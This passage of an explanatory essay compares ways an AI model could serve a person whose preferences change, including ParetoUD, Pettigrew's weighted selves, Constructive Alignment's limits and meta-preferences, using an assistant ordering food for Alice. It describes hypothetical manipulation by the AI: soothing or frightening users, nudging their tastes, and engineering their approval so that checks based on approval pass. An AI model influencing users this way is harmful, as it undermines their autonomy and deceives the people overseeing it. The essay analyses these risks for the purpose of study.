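Unlike the other objectives, ParetoUD allows influence that every version of the person welcomes. It extends a test that the philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposed for nudges, which are small pushes toward a choice. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein had suggested that a nudge is legitimate if the person afterwards judges herself better off. Pettigrew objected that a manipulative nudge could produce that judgement, so he required her to approve both before and after.

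The rule works well for Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Once in either career, Taylor would prefer it to the other. But every version of Taylor agrees that staying undecided is worst, so the assistant may encourage either career.

Diana's case shows how one version of a person can block every nudge. When she is tired, she scores each step without a nudge at 10 and each nudge at −100. Over ten steps, she scores inaction at 100. A single nudge lowers the total to 9 × 10 − 100 = −10, so any policy that includes one fails the test. Once she has energy, she scores inaction at −100 a step and a nudge at +100, so she would prefer as many nudges as possible. But the rule requires both versions to agree, and the tired Diana's scores apply even to steps at which she is no longer tired, so the trainer may not nudge her even when she wants it to.

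For Alice, the result depends on what else the assistant could order. The scores below are invented.

| Option | Alice when she gave the instruction | Alice when she asks for fast food |
|---|---|---|
| No order | 0 | 0 |
| Burger | −5 | 4 |
| Grilled chicken wrap | 1 | 2 |

If the burger is the only food available, the assistant may not order anything. If the wrap is also available, it should order the wrap, since both versions of Alice prefer that to ordering nothing. A good friend might well suggest the wrap too.

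But the rule counts the scores of every version of Alice that the assistant could bring about, not only the two she has been. Suppose the assistant could frighten her into distrusting all restaurant food, and that this version of her would score the wrap at −1. That version's objection would rule out the wrap, even though she will never exist if the assistant behaves well. The more ways a system can change people, the more possible versions of them could object.

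Inaction isn't neutral for Alice either, because an assistant that places no order in effect follows her earlier instruction, at least until she phones the restaurant herself. Carroll and colleagues accept that the rule is very cautious and suggest that if no action passes it, developers should ask whether to build the system at all. *Constructive Alignment* objects that real systems inevitably influence their users, so a rule that usually recommends inaction gives developers little guidance.

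### Philosophers on choosing for a later self

Parfit asked whether a person has any reason to fulfil a past desire that he no longer has. Most people would say that a man of fifty needn't write poems just because he longed to be a poet at fifteen. That counts against the initial objective. But Parfit also noted that only some desires depend on our still having them later. Someone who wants to go swimming this evening usually wants to go only if she still feels like it then. Alice's instruction doesn't depend on this, since she gave it for a time when she would no longer feel like following it. So a later craving doesn't cancel it the way losing interest cancels a plan to swim.

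Parfit also described a *present-aim theory*, on which people should act on the aims they have now and needn't give special weight to their future ones. Carroll and colleagues compare this with the initial objective, perhaps in a version that restarts at every step. Such an assistant would encourage Derek to write while he was ambitious and stop once he disliked it. It would also drop Alice's rule as soon as she asked, unless she still cared about keeping it.

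*Transformative Experience* (Paul, 2014) discusses experiences, such as having a child, that can change what a person cares about and that she can't fully imagine beforehand. If Paul is right, Derek's early enthusiasm is a poor guide to life as a poet, because he doesn't know what that life is like. This weakens the case for serving his initial objective, but it doesn't show that an assistant should serve his final one, because the experience also produces the self who looks back on it. Alice's choice is much less transformative. She knows what burgers and salads taste like, so both versions of her have the experience they need to judge.

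Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) is about people trying to acquire a value they don't yet fully have, such as a student who takes a music class hoping to learn to love the music. Callard argues that gradually learning to value something is rational, although Carroll and colleagues group her with Paul among philosophers who deny that decisions that change the self have a rational basis. Alice may be aspiring in this sense, trying to become someone who enjoys healthy food. Her craving would then be a normal difficulty in learning, and an assistant that served each momentary want would keep interrupting her.

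Callard's aspirants can't say exactly what they will value when they succeed, so no one could write the scores of the future Alice who loves vegetables into a formula. Aspirants may also never succeed. Both problems count against making her the judge under the privileged objective, which Callard's view might seem to favour.

Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) offers a method. A person scores each option from the standpoint of each of her selves and takes a weighted average. If the earlier Alice gets weight *w* and the later one 1 − *w*, the food options score as follows:

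Burger = −5*w* + 4(1 − *w*) = 4 − 9*w*

Wrap = 1*w* + 2(1 − *w*) = 2 − *w*

The burger beats placing no order if *w* is below 4/9, but it beats the wrap only if *w* is below 1/4. Unlike the rule of unanimity, this method always gives an answer. It also assumes that both Alices' scores are on the same scale, an assumption ParetoUD does not make.

Several of the eight objectives amount to different ways of weighting a person's selves. The initial objective puts all the weight on the first self, and the natural-shifts objective weights each self by how likely it would be without the system. Under the real-time and final objectives, the weights depend on who the person becomes. These two easily reward influence because the system can affect which self's preferences count. Fixed weights remove that reward, but as Derek's case shows, a system may still change someone in the course of satisfying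 the self whose preferences count.

Paul wasn't persuaded by Pettigrew's method. Carroll and colleagues consider it a significant advance but see problems with it. They ask who would choose the weights in practice and point out that a person who reconsiders the weights at every decision may make plans she won't keep. Alice might set *w* at 0.5 in the morning and 0.1 when she is hungry, and the assistant would again have to decide which of her wants to serve. They also doubt that people can cleanly separate what they want now from how much they care about their other selves.

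Other philosophers reject adding up moments at all. James Griffin criticised the "totting-up" model, on which a life goes as well as the sum of its moments. Connie Rosati describes a view on which the story people tell of their lives contributes to their well-being in its own right. If that view is right, bad years that led to something Derek valued might count for less, and the sums in the table of objectives would not reflect this.

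### Judging how a want changes

Since every way of choosing among the versions of a person has serious problems, some researchers propose judging how the person changes. Franklin and colleagues distinguish *meta-preferences*, which are about what one's preferences should be, from *preference-change preferences*, which are about how one's preferences form. Alice might want to like vegetables more, and she might accept encouragement and recipes to get there but not scare stories. On one account that Franklin and colleagues discuss, learning and deliberately training one's own character are acceptable, while induced addiction and undetectable influence are not, because they prevent people from understanding why they want what they want.

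An assistant following this approach would ask Alice about both kinds of preference when she gave the instruction. It would not soothe her worries to make her easier to please unless she had agreed to that. When she later asked for fast food, it would weigh how much she cared about the rule against how much she wanted the burger. Franklin and colleagues say that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong ordinary preference. They also warn against assuming that the calm self is the true one, since some people feel their real preferences emerge in emotional moments.

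*Constructive Alignment* turns several such wishes into limits on what a system may do. The system tries to improve the person's well-being, which it can only estimate, and it may use only policies that respect those limits. The table applies the five proposed limits to Alice.

| Limit | What it requires | What it would mean for Alice |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Conflict between urges, goals, identity and values stays below a set level | Don't tempt her with burger offers while she is trying to eat well |
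| Reflective endorsement | At the end of the period, the person has few regrets about what happened | Refuse if she would regret the meal, and comply if she would resent the refusal |
| Bounded influence | Her preferences stay near those she would have under a baseline policy | Don't gradually talk her into new tastes |
| Epistemic integrity | Factual errors that affect her preferences don't grow | Don't play down real health risks |
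| Empowerment under uncertainty | When it is unclear what she wants, keep her options open | Ask her, and don't sign her up for a year of either kind of meal |

The limit on regrets has the same weakness as the final objective, because Alice would have no regrets if the assistant had soothed her worries. The limit on factual errors would rule out the soothing if the assistant had misled her about her health. If it had soothed her with true statements alone, only the limit on influence could rule that out.

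That limit adds up how far the person is from the baseline at each step. Suppose Alice's fondness for fast food would stay at 5 out of 10 without the assistant, but soothing raises it to 6, 7 and 8 over three weeks. By the third week the total is 1 + 2 + 3 = 6, which exceeds a limit of 5. But a welcome change of a single point, such as a lasting taste for vegetables, would also exceed that limit in the sixth week, because the point is counted again every week. A second cap is supposed to limit the speed of change, but the published formula limits only the distance from the baseline at any one time.

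How much an assistant may influence Alice also depends on the choice of baseline. A good human dietitian would change her tastes far more than no help at all, so an assistant measured against a dietitian could influence her more. *Constructive Alignment* acknowledges that the baseline, the size of the limits and the list itself are moral choices, and that a baseline of no intervention is unsuitable where someone's existing course is harmful, as with addiction. The proposal makes these choices explicit but doesn't say how to make them.

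In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman and colleagues want systems to record why people hold their preferences. They hope these records, which they call *thick models of value*, will help distinguish a change that a person would endorse on reflection from drift caused by pressure or manipulation. In one of their examples, an assistant asks a user what she means by health and learns that she wants vitality and joy, not the longest possible life. An occasional burger with friends might fit Alice's instruction well if she meant the same, but it would not if she was following a cardiologist's orders.

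Knowing Alice's reasons would help an assistant more than another number would, because the assistant could check whether those reasons still apply. She could have several reasons, though, or not know what they are. Edelman and colleagues describe their approach as still mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), by Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll, Matija Franklin and Hal Ashton, moves further from the individual's wants. It argues that AI systems should meet standards that suit their social role and that the people affected have negotiated and agreed on. What Alice's assistant should do would then depend on what kind of assistant it is. A health coach she had asked to enforce a diet might be right to refuse the order, as a human coach would. A general assistant might remind her of the rule once and then place the order. The assistant would not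 have to decide which Alice is the real one, but the people negotiating the standards would face a similar question.

### When wishes about change have changed too

All these proposals face the objection that a system can also shape people's wishes about how they change. An assistant could persuade Alice that strict rules are unhealthy and that she should want to be more relaxed about food. She would then approve of both the burger and the way she came to want it. This is the problem of engineered endorsement again, except that the assistant engineers approval of the process instead of the goal.

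Recording her wishes about change at the start, before the assistant can affect them, would prevent this. But it would have the same weakness as the initial objective, since she could no longer revise a foolish rule about how she may change. Her first answers wouldn't be free of influence either, because she may have learned from years of diet advertising to distrust her appetite.

The economist David George offers a partial answer, arguing that most changes affect ordinary preferences but not second-order ones (preferences about what to want). Even when both change, people can judge the result as long as the two don't move together. If Alice comes to want more burgers but still wishes she didn't, her wish is useful evidence. The argument is weakest for a system that talks with someone every day about both her habits and her ideals, since it could move them together.

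Limits that don't depend on Alice's approval, such as the ban on increasing her factual errors, are harder for an assistant to get around by persuading her. But someone else has to set them, and might do so badly or paternalistically. Carroll and colleagues conclude that developers will face a trade-off between being too cautious and having to make difficult judgements about which influence is acceptable. They are cautiously optimistic, because people help one another well enough without a settled theory of acceptable influence.

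When Alice gives the instruction, she and her assistant could settle part of the matter in advance. The assistant can ask how she wants to be able to cancel it, and she might decide that a cancellation should take effect the next morning. A craving will usually have passed by then, but a real change of mind will probably remain. If she had good reasons to cancel, she would miss one burger. The delay would not protect her from a change that the assistant had produced over several months, because she would still want the burger in the morning. For that protection, she would have to rely on how developers train the assistant and on someone outside the conversation who checks how it affects its users' wants.
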